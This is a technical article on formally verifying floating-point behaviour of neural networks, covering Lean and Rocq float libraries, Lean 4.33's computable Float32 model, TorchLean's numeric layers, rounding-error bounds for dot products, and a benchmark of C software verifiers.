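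Rounding on the reals loses the sign of zero. The float product of −2^−100 and 2^−100 is −0, while R returns the real number 0, which has no sign. This doesn't affect a sum or a comparison, but it matters if the program later divides by the result. The real-number layer also can't express bit-for-bit agreement, because two bit patterns have the value 0. NaN doesn't exist in that layer, so a proof that a network never returns NaN has to use the layer of binary floats.

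R is also awkward to evaluate, because it takes real numbers, which a kernel generally can't compute with. In the example with 2^24 + 1, a user proves that the number lies between 2^24 and 2^25 and that its scaled value is a tie. Doing this by hand for each of 784 products would be tedious.

*Neural Network Verification for the Masses (of AI graduates)* (2019) defines a perceptron, a network with a single neuron, in Coq. When Coq evaluated the perceptron on the input [1, 1], it produced a few hundred lines of partly evaluated functions instead of a readable number.

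Flocq also provides operations that use only integers, with proofs that their results match those defined by rounding real numbers. A proof assistant's kernel can run these integer operations, though not always quickly. For example, computing 2^100 + 2^−100 exactly before rounding requires a 201-bit integer, and almost all of those bits have no effect on the rounded result.

### FloatSpec and Flean

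Lean has had much less of this material than Rocq. In October 2026, Fountoulakis and colleagues searched Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and found that 13 of its roughly 182,000 theorems and lemmas were about numerical methods, all in two files. Several separate libraries have begun to cover the missing material.

FloatSpec, from the Beneficial AI Foundation, is the closest library to a Lean version of Flocq. Its page in Lean's package index, Reservoir's *FloatSpec* (2026), lists a release from September 2026. The library has both of Flocq's layers and states many results as specifications, with conditions on the inputs and a guarantee about the output.

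According to the FloatLib paper, FloatSpec can compute an exact sum of two floats, but its rounded IEEE operations are marked "noncomputable". Lean can't compile a noncomputable definition into a program, though one can still prove theorems about it. FloatSpec also includes proofs that connect its 64-bit operations to Lean's built-in float model.

*Flean*, by MinusGix, instead uses definitions that work over any ordered field, including the rationals and the reals. A user can prove general facts over the reals and, at least in principle, run the same definitions on fractions. Flean covers all five IEEE rounding modes. It proves that each of the four basic operations returns the rounded exact result, with a relative error of at most 2^−P for rounding to nearest and 2^(1−P) for the other modes.

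Division takes some extra work because a quotient can have infinitely many binary digits, and an algorithm can compute only finitely many of them before it rounds. Flean's proof relies on a lemma that rounding gives the same result everywhere between (n − 1)E and (n + 1)E, if n is odd and large enough. If the algorithm finds that the true quotient lies in that interval, it can round nE instead.

MinusGix wrote much of Flean with Claude and says that it could still contain mistakes. Since the kernel checks the proofs, a person needs to read only the definitions and theorem statements.

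### Formats with one bit of precision

Machine learning increasingly uses formats much smaller than float32, and IEEE is preparing a standard for them called P3109. *FLoPS* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2026) formalizes a draft of it in Lean. A P3109 format can have as few as three bits in total and one bit of precision. Each has a single zero and a single NaN, and in signed formats NaN takes the bit pattern that IEEE 754 uses for −0. When a result is too large, an operation can saturate, returning the largest finite number instead of infinity.

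Chang and colleagues describe each finite value as a pair of integers, m and e. They prove that these values, together with NaN and any infinities, correspond one to one with the bit patterns and with the numbers they stand for, so a theorem proved about the pairs also applies to the bits. An operation computes the exact result, rounds it as if exponents had no upper limit, then saturates if necessary.

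Flocq's definition of rounding does not work for P3109 formats with one bit of precision. Every nonzero number in these formats is a power of two or the negative of one, so the significand m is always 1 or −1. The number 3 lies halfway between 2 and 4, but both have an odd m, so the usual rule of rounding ties to an even m can't choose between them. P3109 uses the parity of the exponent to break the tie instead, so the rounding function rnd in FLoPS takes the exponent as an additional input.

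P3109 also allows stochastic rounding, which goes up or down at random. It can round the smaller of two numbers up and the larger one down, which breaks Flocq's rule that rounding never reverses order. Chang and colleagues found that a weaker rule is enough for their proofs: if x ≤ v and v is in the format, then x never rounds above v.

They also examined what happens to known algorithms. FastTwoSum adds two floats a and b and recovers the rounding error in three steps:

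s = R(a + b), z = R(s − a), t = R(b − z).

Under rounding to nearest, t is exactly a + b − s if a's exponent is at least as large as b's and the sum stays in range. Chang and colleagues proved that t is also exact when s saturates, in any rounding mode. For example, if a is the largest finite number and b is positive, then s = a, z = 0 and t = b. Another algorithm, ExtractScalar, which splits off the leading part of a number, loses one of its known guarantees when the precision is one bit.

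The formalization exposed several errors in the draft standard, which the working group has since corrected. FloatLib's developers, who separately formalized a later draft, compared 529,152 results from the two libraries and found no differences. This is good evidence that both teams interpreted the shared parts of the standard the same way.

### Flocq and neural networks

No published proof about a neural network appears to use Flocq itself. The closest work is TorchLean, whose numerical definitions George and colleagues modelled on Flocq's. For proofs, TorchLean's *Float32* includes a type that rounds on the reals and has no infinities or NaN.

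The port includes Flocq's format families. TorchLean's *Flocq-style formats (FIX / FLX / FLT)* recommends the fixed-point family for reasoning about quantized values, which lie on an evenly spaced grid. For a single rounding, TorchLean's *Floating-Point Error Bounds* bounds the error by half the spacing between adjacent floats and expresses the rounded value as x(1 + δ). It leaves dot products to further work.

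## Float arithmetic that the kernel can compute

A kernel can compute float arithmetic defined by bit-level semantics, in which each operation is a function that takes bit patterns, computes with integers and returns a bit pattern. These functions cover infinities, NaN and both zeros, and the kernel can unfold every step. It can't run a rounding function on the real numbers, although such a function works well in proofs. If a user defines a whole network at the bit level, including the order of its additions, the kernel can compute the output for a given input and so prove a theorem that the network returns that output.

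### Adding 0.1 and 0.2

The float32 numbers nearest to 0.1 and 0.2 have the same fraction bits, and their exponent fields are 123 and 124. A bit-level definition adds them in four steps:

1. Unpack the bits. The fraction bits form the integer 5,033,165, and restoring the leading 1 adds 2^23, which gives 13,421,773. The exponent field minus 150 gives the power of two, so the numbers are 13,421,773 · 2^−27 and 13,421,773 · 2^−26.
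2. Add the integers. On the common scale 2^−27, the second integer doubles to 26,843,546, and the exact sum is 40,265,319 · 2^−27.
3. Round. The sum has 26 bits, two more than float32 allows. Dividing it by 4 gives 10,066,329 with remainder 3. The remainder is more than half of 4, so the result rounds up to 10,066,330 · 2^−25.
4. Repack. Removing the leading 1 leaves the fraction 1,677,722, and the exponent field is −25 + 150 = 125.

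In float32, 0.1 + 0.2 evaluates to the float32 number nearest to 0.3, so 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 is true. The equation is false in 64-bit arithmetic because the exact sum of the stored values of 0.1 and 0.2 lies halfway between two neighbouring floats and rounds up, while 0.3 rounds to the lower one.

Multiplication works the same way, except that it multiplies the integers and adds the exponents. The definition also needs separate rules for special values. For example, ∞ − ∞ gives NaN, and a finite result that is too large after rounding becomes an infinity.

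When two numbers differ greatly in size, most bits of their exact sum can't affect the rounded result. A float32 sum needs at most 278 bits, which a kernel can handle, but the Lean library FloatLib avoids computing the unneeded ones. Correct rounding depends only on the bits to keep, the first dropped bit, and whether any later bit is 1. FloatLib can therefore drop the last j bits early, as long as it sets the lowest remaining bit to 1 whenever it has dropped a 1.

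In the FloatLib paper, George and colleagues prove that dropping low bits early, and setting the last remaining bit to 1 if any dropped bit was 1, doesn't change the rounded result if the final rounding still has at least two bits to drop. With only one left, the result can be wrong. For example, 5/4 should round to 1. The numerator 5 is 101 in binary. Dropping its last bit early leaves 10, and setting the last remaining bit to 1 gives 11, or 3. The fraction is now 3/2, which is a tie and rounds to 2.

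### Lean's float model

Until August 2026, Lean's kernel could not compute arithmetic on Lean's own Float32 type. A LeanSearch entry from June 2026 lists Float32 addition as an opaque function that compiles to C's addition operator. Users who wanted to reason about floats had to define their own type, as several Lean libraries did.

Version 4.33.0 changed this. According to the release notes, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026), Float32 is now a wrapper around a type called Float32.Model, whose values are 32-bit unsigned integers. An operation unpacks these bits into one of four forms:

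- an infinity with a sign
- NaN
- a zero with a sign
- a finite number with a sign, a positive integer and an exponent.

It then computes the result, rounds it, and packs it back into 32 bits. Compiled programs still use the processor's float instructions, so they run as fast as before.

The release notes include a one-line proof that 0.1 + 0.2 ≠ 0.3 for 64-bit floats. The proof is `rfl`, Lean's name for the fact that a thing equals itself. The kernel computes both sides, compares them and gets "true".

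The kernel can check the earlier examples in the same way, both the neuron whose output depends on the order of its additions and the float32 SoftSign whose output falls as its input rises. Lean's model includes the division and absolute value that SoftSign needs. Lean can also build a Float32 directly from a 32-bit pattern, so an importer can copy finite weights from a file without converting them to decimals.

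A network also needs loops, which the kernel must unfold. It could not reduce `Fin.foldl`, a standard Lean loop that combines terms from left to right, until version 4.33.0. In that release, a setting also replaced the machine's stack size as the limit on the kernel's recursion depth. A long sum may require a higher limit, but whether it exceeds the limit no longer depends on the machine.

Even a small network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs needs 79,400 multiplications and about as many additions. For each one, the kernel has to unpack the operands, then round and repack the result. No timings for a whole float32 network in Lean's kernel appear to have been published.

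Each such computation also covers only one input, so it can't prove robustness. It can confirm a counterexample, such as the ones Murray found, as long as the definition follows the program's order of operations.

For very small formats, a proof can cover every input at once. opencompl's *fp.lean* describes float operations as circuits of logic gates, so that an automatic tactic can prove statements about all bit patterns. One example proves that multiplying by 1 leaves every non-NaN float in one 8-bit format unchanged. The developers also compare their operations with those of two other libraries on every input.

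### One NaN and two kinds of equality

Float32 has 16,777,214 bit patterns that mean NaN, and Float32.Model allows only one of them. According to Lean's documentation, platforms differ in which NaN they return when a program adds two NaNs. A function in Lean's logic always gives the same result for the same arguments, so a definition that kept the other patterns would be wrong on some platforms. Lean therefore replaces any NaN with the allowed one when a program reads the bits of a float, which hides the differences between processors.

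CompCert instead defines NaN results separately for each processor family. The Isabelle library *IEEE Floating Point* added a version with a single NaN in 2023. A model with a single NaN is simpler, but it can't describe a program that stores information in a NaN's fraction bits. Few neural networks would do that, since a NaN in the output usually means something has gone wrong.

With only one NaN, Lean can use ordinary logical equality for floats, in addition to the comparison from IEEE 754:

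| Statement | Logical equality, = | IEEE comparison, == |
|---|---|---|
| NaN equals NaN | true | false |
| +0 equals −0 | false | true |

Logical equality compares bit patterns, so every float equals itself, and equal inputs to a function give equal outputs. A claim of bit-for-bit agreement has to use logical equality.

The special values also affect how one defines ReLU. Over the reals, "x if x > 0, otherwise 0" and "0 if x < 0, otherwise x" are the same function, but over floats they differ at NaN and −0. Both comparisons are false for these inputs, so the first version returns +0 and the second returns x unchanged. A proof about a particular program has to use the same version as that program.

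### What stays opaque

Lean's model covers addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, square root, comparisons and some conversions, which are enough for a ReLU network. The exponential, tanh and the trigonometric functions remain opaque, so the kernel can't evaluate a network that uses Lean's own versions of them to compute sigmoid, tanh or softmax.

Lean's developers model only operations that every supported platform implements identically. This excludes the exponential, because mathematical libraries often return results that differ in the last bit. An exponential is hard to round correctly because it can lie extremely close to the midpoint between two floats, and deciding which side it is on may require computing many more digits than the format has.

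FloatLib shows that a computable definition is still possible. For posits, an alternative to IEEE floats, it bounds e^x between two fractions and narrows the gap until both lie on the same side of the rounding threshold. This always ends because the threshold is a fraction and e^x is irrational for every nonzero fraction x, so the two are never equal. FloatLib's exponential for ordinary binary floats is only an approximation, without a proof of correct rounding.

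Conversion between float32 and 64-bit floats is opaque in both directions. A user would have to define the conversions separately to evaluate in the kernel a program that multiplies float32 numbers but adds the products in 64 bits. The list of modelled operations also lacks fused multiply-add. The documentation describes the conversion from Float32 to signed 8-bit integers as opaque, although Lean's *Init.Data.Float.Model.Float32* already defines it for the underlying model.

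Lean's developers advise against building a large library on top of this model. They recommend writing a separate library, proving that its operations match the model's, and using those proofs to transfer theorems to Float32. FloatLib has begun to do this, and George and colleagues list matching proofs for square root and for addition and subtraction of finite numbers. With these proofs, a theorem about FloatLib's x + y + z also applies to Lean's Float32 if x, y, z and x + y are finite. The list doesn't include multiplication, which every neuron uses.

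### Tested against hardware, not proved

A kernel-checked theorem about Float32 is a theorem about the model. Lean's developers have compared the model with the processor's operations on cases from Berkeley TestFloat, a standard test suite, and report extensive tests on all supported platforms. They also require that code in other languages not change the processor's floating-point settings, such as the one that replaces subnormal results with zero.

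Tests like these are strong evidence because the basic operations have an exact standard, and many independent groups have tested processors against it. But the tests can't cover all 2^64 pairs of float32 inputs. They also check only single operations on processors that Lean supports, so they don't show that a GPU library adds a neuron's products in the same order as a Lean definition.

Lean's `native_decide` tactic offers a faster kind of proof by compiling a yes-or-no question, running it directly on the hardware and accepting the answer. It can prove that the float sine of 0 equals 0 under the IEEE comparison, which the kernel can't do. Each use adds an axiom to the theorem, so users can list a theorem's axioms to see whether it relies on compiled code. If a processor's sum differed from the model's, `native_decide` could prove a statement that the kernel could refute by computation.

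Kernel evaluation still depends on software, the kernel itself. Lean 4.33.0 also fixed several soundness bugs in the kernel, which could let it accept a false theorem. According to the Lean Language Reference, some also affected Lean's comparator tool for checking proofs, unless users added an independent checker such as nanoda.

### TorchLean's four numeric layers

TorchLean, the Lean library for neural networks, had a bit-level float32 type before Lean did. It lets one network definition use several kinds of numbers, which TorchLean's documentation groups into four layers. The expression a + b has a different meaning in each:

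| Layer | Meaning of a + b |
|---|---|
| Real numbers | the exact sum |
| FP32 | the exact sum rounded to float32, as a real number |
| IEEE32Exec | a bit pattern computed with integers, including special values |
| Native code | the result from the processor, GPU or library |

The first three layers have definitions in Lean. FP32, which follows Flocq, suits proofs about error. IEEE32Exec is better for running a network and for seeing what happens with NaN, infinities and signed zeros.

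The theorems that connect IEEE32Exec to FP32 have the same form as the correctness theorems in Flocq and FloatLib: if the inputs and the result are finite, the bit pattern that IEEE32Exec computes represents the number that FP32 gives. In the TorchLean paper, George and colleagues prove this for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root. Minimum and maximum are simpler because on finite numbers they return one of their inputs unchanged.

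The theorems also combine, so if every step of a calculation stays finite, one can replace bit patterns with rounded real numbers throughout. An error bound proved for FP32 then applies to the result that IEEE32Exec computes. A second set of theorems does not assume that results are finite. These theorems use a version of val that returns either a real number or "none", so an overflow or a NaN appears in the theorem statement.

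The theorems that connect FP32 and IEEE32Exec don't cover the exponential, so it again needs separate treatment. In FP32 it is the real exponential followed by rounding. IEEE32Exec approximates it with its own fixed method, and a GPU library may use yet another.

No theorem connects IEEE32Exec to the native layer. TorchLean's users can instead assume `RuntimeFloat32MatchesIEEE32Exec`, which includes the claims that Lean's compiled Float32 and IEEE32Exec agree on finite sums and products and on ReLU. A similar set of assumptions covers GPU code. A theorem that depends on one of these assumptions must list it as a condition, so a reader can see what still needs testing.

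The TorchLean paper's description of Lean's built-in floats as opaque to the kernel was correct when George and colleagues wrote it, but it is out of date as of Lean 4.33.0. For the operations that Lean now models, one should be able to split the assumption about compiled Float32 into two parts. The first is that IEEE32Exec agrees with Lean's model, which one could prove because both are Lean definitions. The second is that compiled code matches Lean's model, which would remain an assumption, though Lean's developers have tested it. The assumptions about GPUs do not change.

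According to *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, TorchLean users can now choose between Lean's native Float32 and FloatLib's float32 arithmetic when they train a network on a CPU. George and colleagues tested FloatLib's arithmetic with more than 102 million TestFloat comparisons across its binary formats and found no differences.

### What the run times measure

TorchLean's paper directly compares the speed of PyTorch and IEEE32Exec in one experiment. A neural network steers a physical system, and another provides a Lyapunov function, a quantity that must not increase as the system moves. Part of the training searches for states where this condition fails and adjusts the networks so that it holds there. With the same starting weights and settings, that part took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds with IEEE32Exec, roughly 80,000 times as long.

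The 1,212 seconds almost certainly measure ordinary execution with floats simulated in software, not kernel evaluation. George and colleagues don't report the command they used, but a TorchLean training loop is an input/output program, which kernels don't run. TorchLean's *Execution Modes and Runners* gives two ways to start such programs. `lean --run` uses Lean's interpreter, and `lake exe` runs a compiled executable. Kernel evaluation of the same arithmetic would probably be slower.

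The arithmetic may not account for all of the slowdown. TorchLean represents a table of numbers as a function from positions to values, which is convenient in proofs. George and colleagues mention that repeated training updates can build long chains of these functions, and that TorchLean can convert them to arrays for speed. The two runs also didn't perform exactly the same calculation, since nine of the ten candidate states had a positive loss in PyTorch and seven did in TorchLean.

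TorchLean uses faster arithmetic for larger tests. One test has 30 problems about digit images, in the format of the annual verifier competition. Lean recomputes bounds on the network's outputs and reports "safe" if those bounds rule out a violation. The simplest method proved none of the 30 problems. Two better methods proved six each, in about 23 and 14 seconds, while an external program proved 13.

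These checks use Lean's runtime Float, the processor's 64-bit arithmetic. George and colleagues chose it to demonstrate the competition format, not agreement with float32 programs. They call the results "Lean-verified", but the results are weaker than kernel-checked theorems because they show only that a checking program accepted the bounds. A theorem about the network would require a proof that the checker is correct and kernel-checked evidence that it accepted the bounds.

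If a checker computes an interval with runtime Float, which rounds to nearest, the interval can exclude the exact value unless the checker widens it. In float32, for instance, adding 1 to 2^24 this way gives the interval [2^24, 2^24], which doesn't contain the exact sum. For IEEE32Exec, TorchLean has interval arithmetic that rounds the endpoints outward, with proofs that each operation's interval contains the exact result.

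According to TorchLean's *Two-Stage Verification Workflows*, one current format for files imported from the verifier α,β-CROWN doesn't include a proof of the bounds, so Lean can check only the file's structure and metadata.

### Rocq's 64-bit floats and rounding twice

For speed, Rocq's primitive floats use the processor's 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, and axioms connect them to Flocq's definitions. In the FloatLib paper, George and colleagues cite experiments in which this kind of arithmetic shortened the time to check whole proofs. But the user has to trust both the processor's arithmetic and the axioms. Lean's kernel computes floats with integers, so it doesn't require trust in either.

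Rocq has no primitive float32 type. One could evaluate a float32 network by doing each operation in float64 and rounding the result to float32, but rounding twice can give a different answer from rounding once. For example, the exact number 1 + 2^−24 + 2^−54 lies just above the midpoint between 1 and the next float32 number, 1 + 2^−23, so it should round up. Rounding to float64 first removes the 2^−54 and leaves exactly the midpoint. Ties go to the even neighbour, so the second rounding gives 1.

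Double rounding, first to a 64-bit float and then to float32, can fail only when the first rounding moves a result onto the midpoint between two neighbouring float32 numbers. The first rounding can't carry a result past a midpoint, because every midpoint is itself a 64-bit float and rounding never reverses the order of two numbers.

For a single basic operation on float32 numbers, that never happens unless the exact result was already a midpoint:

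- A product of two 24-bit integers has at most 48 bits, and a 64-bit float has 53 bits of precision. The first rounding changes nothing.
- A sum either fits in 53 bits or has one term much smaller than the other. In the second case, the smaller term is less than 1/32 of the float32 spacing at the larger term. The nearest midpoint is at least a quarter of that spacing away, so the 64-bit result can't reach it.
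- For a quotient in the normal range, choose a scale on which the nearby midpoints are 25-bit odd integers. The quotient is then an integer K divided by an integer n below 2^24. Its distance from a midpoint M is |K − Mn|/n, which is either 0 or more than 2^−24. The first rounding moves it by at most 2^−29.

Similar arguments cover square roots and subnormal quotients. In general, rounding twice gives the same result as rounding once for these operations if the wider format has at least 2p + 2 bits of precision, where p is the precision of the narrower one. For float32 this means 50 bits, and 64-bit floats have 53.

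The rule doesn't extend to fused multiply-add. For example, (1,025 · 2^−27) · (1,047,553 · 2^−27) + 1 is exactly 1 + 2^−24 + 2^−54, the number from the example above, because 1,025 · 1,047,553 = 2^30 + 1. A float32 fused multiply-add returns 1 + 2^−23, but a 64-bit fused multiply-add rounded to float32 returns 1.

The second rounding also has to follow every operation. A program that keeps its running total in 64 bits and rounds only at the end gets 1 for 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, while float32 arithmetic gives 0. The rule also doesn't help with functions such as the exponential, because their 64-bit values are usually already approximations. For some of these functions, TorchLean can use Lean's 64-bit runtime and round the answer to float32, and George and colleagues treat that result as one the user has to trust.

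## Carrying a theorem across the gap with an error bound

The rounding premise is that the deployed network D's scores differ from the exact model N's by at most ε, and an error bound supplies that ε. A theorem about N then carries over to D if the theorem's margin is larger than ε.

Suppose a property requires an output to exceed a threshold t. If N(x) ≥ t + δ, |D(x) − N(x)| ≤ ε and ε < δ, then

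D(x) ≥ N(x) − ε ≥ t + δ − ε > t.

Robustness depends on comparing two scores, and rounding can change both. If it changes the score of class a by at most ε_a and that of class b by at most ε_b, then a still scores higher than b in the program whenever a's exact score exceeds b's by more than ε_a + ε_b. The comparison adds no error, because a rounded difference always has the right sign.

This argument excludes the near-zero margins that Jia and Rinard's attack relies on. It can also exclude a proof whose conclusion is true of the program, since the program can be correct even when the margin is below ε.

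### The error of one dot product

In the normal range, each float32 operation multiplies the exact result by a factor between 1 − u and 1 + u, where u = 2^−24. A neuron with n inputs rounds each product w_i x_i once, and the product picks up another factor in every addition it passes through. Adding n numbers takes n − 1 additions in any order, so each product collects at most n factors. The program therefore computes

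w_1x_1(1 + θ_1) + … + w_nx_n(1 + θ_n),

where 1 + θ_i lies between (1 − u)^n and (1 + u)^n. If nu < 1, then (1 − u)^n is at least 1 − nu. Since 1 + u is at most 1/(1 − u), it follows that (1 + u)^n is at most 1/(1 − nu). Hence

|θ_i| ≤ γ_n, with γ_n = nu/(1 − nu),

and subtracting the exact sum gives

|error| ≤ γ_n(|w_1x_1| + … + |w_nx_n|).

The derivation does not depend on the order of the additions, so the bound holds for every evaluation order. It also holds for fused multiply-adds, which round less often. A bias b counts as one more term, so it adds |b| to the sum in brackets and changes γ_n to γ_{n+1}.

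For a neuron with 784 inputs, γ_n is about 4.7 · 10^−5. If the absolute values of the products add up to 50 for each of two scores, each score can be off by up to about 0.0023, and their difference by up to about 0.005. A proof with a margin of 0.01 therefore carries over to the program, but a margin of 0.001 is too small.

Actual errors are usually much smaller than the bound, because some roundings go up and others down. But the bound can't be much lower without using more information. For example, a neuron's products might be 1 followed by 783 copies of 2^−24. When the program adds them from left to right, each sum is halfway between two float32 numbers and rounds back to 1. After all 783 additions, the error is 99.9 percent of the bound.

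Knowing the order of the additions can tighten the bound. In a balanced tree, such as the one Yang and colleagues' compiler uses, each product passes through at most ten additions when n is 784. Including the one from the multiplication, it has at most 11 rounding factors, so γ_11 replaces γ_784 and the bound is about 71 times smaller.

For the neuron with weights 2^24, 1 and −2^24 and inputs of 1, the absolute values of the products add up to 2^25 + 1, and γ_3 is about 3 · 2^−24. The bound is therefore about 6, while the exact output is 1, so the argument certifies nothing. This is the right result, because the left-to-right program returns 0. A more careful analysis could use the fact that the products are exact and only the first addition rounds, by at most 1. That still isn't enough, because ε has to be smaller than the margin, which is also 1.

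The bound is large here because it grows with the size of the terms, while the output depends on what remains after they cancel. An attacker can pass a fixed minimum margin by scaling up the last layer, but doing so also scales up the bound. The huge canceling terms in Murray's altered networks would raise the bound, so the false certificates should fail.

### From one neuron to a network

In later layers, the inputs already contain errors. Let x_j be the exact inputs to a neuron and x̂_j the program's inputs, which differ from them by at most e_j. The neuron's output error before activation is then at most

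Σ|w_j|e_j + γ_{n+1}(Σ|w_j|(|x_j| + e_j) + |b|).

The first part is the old error, multiplied by the weights, and the second is the new rounding error.

ReLU never increases an error. If a and b are both positive, max(0, a) and max(0, b) are as far apart as a and b, and otherwise they are no farther apart. ReLU also adds no rounding error, so the error bound on its input holds for its output, which is the next layer's input.

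Errors can grow from one layer to the next. Without biases, a hidden neuron with the 784 inputs from the example has an error of at most 0.0023. In this example, a score in the next layer combines 100 hidden values of at most 50, with weights whose absolute values add up to 10. The errors in the hidden values contribute up to 0.023 to the score's error and the new rounding adds about 0.003, for a total of about 0.026. Comparing two such scores requires a margin of about 0.053, ten times as much as before.

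Each additional layer like this one would multiply the bound by about ten. The bound assumes that every error has the worst possible sign, which hardly ever happens, so it can become too large to be useful for deep networks. We can tighten it somewhat in the last layer, because two scores share the same hidden values. If the weights of classes a and b are w_{aj} and w_{bj}, the errors already in the hidden values change the gap between the two scores by at most Σ|w_{aj} − w_{bj}|e_j, which is often less than the sum of the separate bounds.

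A robustness proof needs one ε that holds for a whole region of inputs. If the pixels lie between 0 and 1, Σ|w_i| is an upper bound on Σ|w_ix_i| in the first layer. In later layers, a verifier that propagates intervals already has a bound on each |x_j|.

Activations that jump from 0 to 1 need separate treatment, since a small error near the jump can change the output by 1. One can apply the margin argument at the hidden neuron. In Brucker and Stell's example of lines in small images, the weighted sum y of four pixels is at most 6.96, and the nearest threshold is 7. If a neuron computes y − 7 in float32, the error is at most γ_5(6.96 + 7), or about 4 · 10^−6. This is far below the gap of 0.04, so the neuron returns the same 0 or 1 as in the exact model, and no error reaches the next layer.

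### When the premises fail

The dot-product bound assumes that nothing overflows, and it can often be used to prove this too. No partial sum exceeds (1 + γ_n)Σ|w_ix_i| in absolute value. If this is below the largest finite float32 number, every partial sum is finite.

Underflow adds almost nothing to the error bound. Only products can lose accuracy this way, by at most 2^−150 each, or about 5 · 10^−43 for 784 products. If the processor replaces subnormal results with zero, each operation can lose up to 2^−126, but the total is still below 2 · 10^−35.

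Lower precision causes much larger errors. If a library converts float32 inputs and weights to TF32, which has 11 bits of precision, rounding to nearest can introduce a relative error of up to 2^−11 in each conversion. With two conversions per product, this adds an error of up to about 0.05 to each score when Σ|w_ix_i| is 50. The gap between two scores can then be off by about 0.1, so the margin of 0.01 is no longer enough.

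If the program also keeps its running total in bfloat16, u is 2^−8. For 784 inputs, nu is about 3, so the condition nu < 1 fails and the bound does not apply. A left-to-right bfloat16 sum of 784 ones stops at 256, because 257 rounds back to 256. According to its documentation, PyTorch by default permits reduced-precision sums when multiplying bfloat16 matrices.

The error bound needs a different constant on some hardware, even when totals are kept in float32. The Ampere tensor cores reconstructed in *Hawkeye* truncate low bits when they align a group of products, so the resulting error depends on the largest product in the group.

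Winograd convolution breaks the derivation in another way, because it adds and subtracts inputs before multiplying them. For weights g₀, g₁ and g₂ and inputs d₀, d₁ and d₂, the simplest version computes the dot product as

(d₀ − d₂)g₀ + (d₁ + d₂)(g₀ + g₁ + g₂)/2 + (d₂ − d₁)(g₀ − g₁ + g₂)/2.

In exact arithmetic this equals d₀g₀ + d₁g₁ + d₂g₂. The method saves multiplications by reusing two of these three products for the neighbouring output.

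With weights 1, 0 and 0 and inputs 1, 0 and 2^25, the exact answer is 1. Σ|w_ix_i| is also 1, so the ordinary bound allows an error of only about 0.0000002. But Winograd first computes 1 − 2^25, which rounds to −2^25 in float32. The three products are then −2^25, 2^24 and 2^24, and the result is 0. The ordinary bound misses this error because the large input has a weight of zero and adds nothing to Σ|w_ix_i|. A valid bound for Winograd must include the size of its intermediate terms.

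### Bounds that a proof assistant has checked

TorchLean's *Float32 Soundness* splits the margin argument into separate Lean lemmas. One bounds the error of the rounded network, and another transfers the inequality. A third widens a box containing the outputs of a two-layer ReLU network over the reals so that it also contains the rounded outputs.

The error lemmas start with single operations. Let x̂ and ŷ be computed values within ε_x and ε_y of the exact values x and y. For a product, TorchLean proves an error of at most

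(|x̂| + ε_x)ε_y + (|ŷ| + ε_y)ε_x + h,

where h is half the spacing between floats at x̂ŷ. For a sum, the bound is ε_x + ε_y plus half the spacing at the result.

TorchLean's *NF Linear Algebra* bounds the error in a dot product by going through the sum from left to right and updating the error bound at each step. For the neuron with weights 2^24, 1 and −2^24, this gives about 4, compared with 6 from γ_3, because it uses the actual size of each partial sum. Unlike the γ_n bound, it holds only for this order of addition and for the particular values in the sum.

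TorchLean's *FP32 Layer Approximation* extends the result to a layer, and TorchLean's *FP32 MLP Approximation* extends it to a two-layer ReLU network and a three-layer tanh network. However, the tanh theorem concludes only that some number ε exists such that the rounded outputs are within ε of the exact ones. This is trivially true for any given input, however large the error, because any two finite lists of numbers are some distance apart.

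According to the documentation, the theorem omits the formula for ε because lower-level functions generate it. Those functions contain an actual bound, and anyone who wants to compare ε with a margin has to use them directly.

For other architectures, TorchLean's *Runtime Approximation* represents a network as a graph of operations. Each node carries its exact function, its rounded function, an error bound and a proof of that bound. A general theorem combines these local bounds in order, so a new operation requires only a local proof.

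By November 2026, FloatLib had a tactic, `roundoff`, that reads an operator's Lean code and proves a rounding bound for every IEEE format. TorchLean had extended its bounds from these small networks to a transformer block, the repeated unit of a large language model, and to a version of softmax that processes its inputs piece by piece. The transformer theorem requires the user to supply limits on the weights and on the exact intermediate values. TorchLean's project page doesn't give the size of the bound for any trained model, so the bound could be too loose to be useful in practice.

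Other proof assistants have similar results for linear algebra. LAProof, a Rocq library by Kellison, Appel and colleagues, proves error bounds for dot products and matrix multiplication that account for underflow. It also connects such a bound to a C program that multiplies a sparse matrix by a vector. Beekman's master's thesis proves an error bound for matrix multiplication in Isabelle/HOL, measured in units in the last place.

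Formally verified robustness certifiers don't necessarily include an error bound. The one written in Dafny has none, but Murray's extension of it adds an error bound to the required margin.

George and colleagues use Lean to check robustness certificates for a linear classifier of 8 by 8 pixel digits, allowing each input to change by 0.02. The classifier labels 349 of 360 test images correctly, and Lean accepts certificates for 318, taking about 0.03 milliseconds each. The standard inequality that Lean checks requires only a positive margin. For such a small model, requiring a slightly larger margin would also cover float32 rounding. If the absolute values of the terms in each score add up to 50, a margin of 0.0004 is enough.

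### Checking the program directly

A software verifier can reason about the float program itself, without an exact model or an error bound ε. It takes C code that makes every operation and its order explicit. ESBMC, for example, translates the code into a logical formula and uses a solver to search for an input that violates the property. A correct proof needs no margin for rounding error and holds for the deployed network as long as the compiler preserves the code's arithmetic.

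Manino and colleagues tested how well this works. Their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, contains 912 C programs, from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. In 450 of them the property holds, and in 462 it fails. Eight verifiers had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per program:

| Verifier | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 |
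| ESBMC | 162 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 |

On average, the tools solved 11 percent of the programs and gave wrong answers on 3 percent. PeSCo's ten errors are the most worrying, because it reported unsafe programs as safe. All the other wrong answers were false alarms. Manino and colleagues all work on ESBMC, and they ran it unmodified, like the other tools.

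Size is the main obstacle. On average, the tools solved 42 percent of the programs with one small layer of two to ten values. The benchmark also includes 331 problems from the neural network verifiers' competition, which involve networks of 64 to 512 neurons. CBMC solved 80 of these and the other seven tools solved none. On one family of networks, ESBMC solved 16 of 108 problems, and ten of those 16 involved networks with hidden layers of only four neurons.

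Mathematical functions cause many of the errors. When Manino and colleagues added the source code of one mathematical library to the 180 programs that call such functions, nearly all the wrong answers from CBMC and Pinaka on those programs disappeared. Progress since then has been uneven. ESBMC went from ten errors in its 2025 version to none in its 2026 version, but the number of programs it solved fell from 231 to 114.

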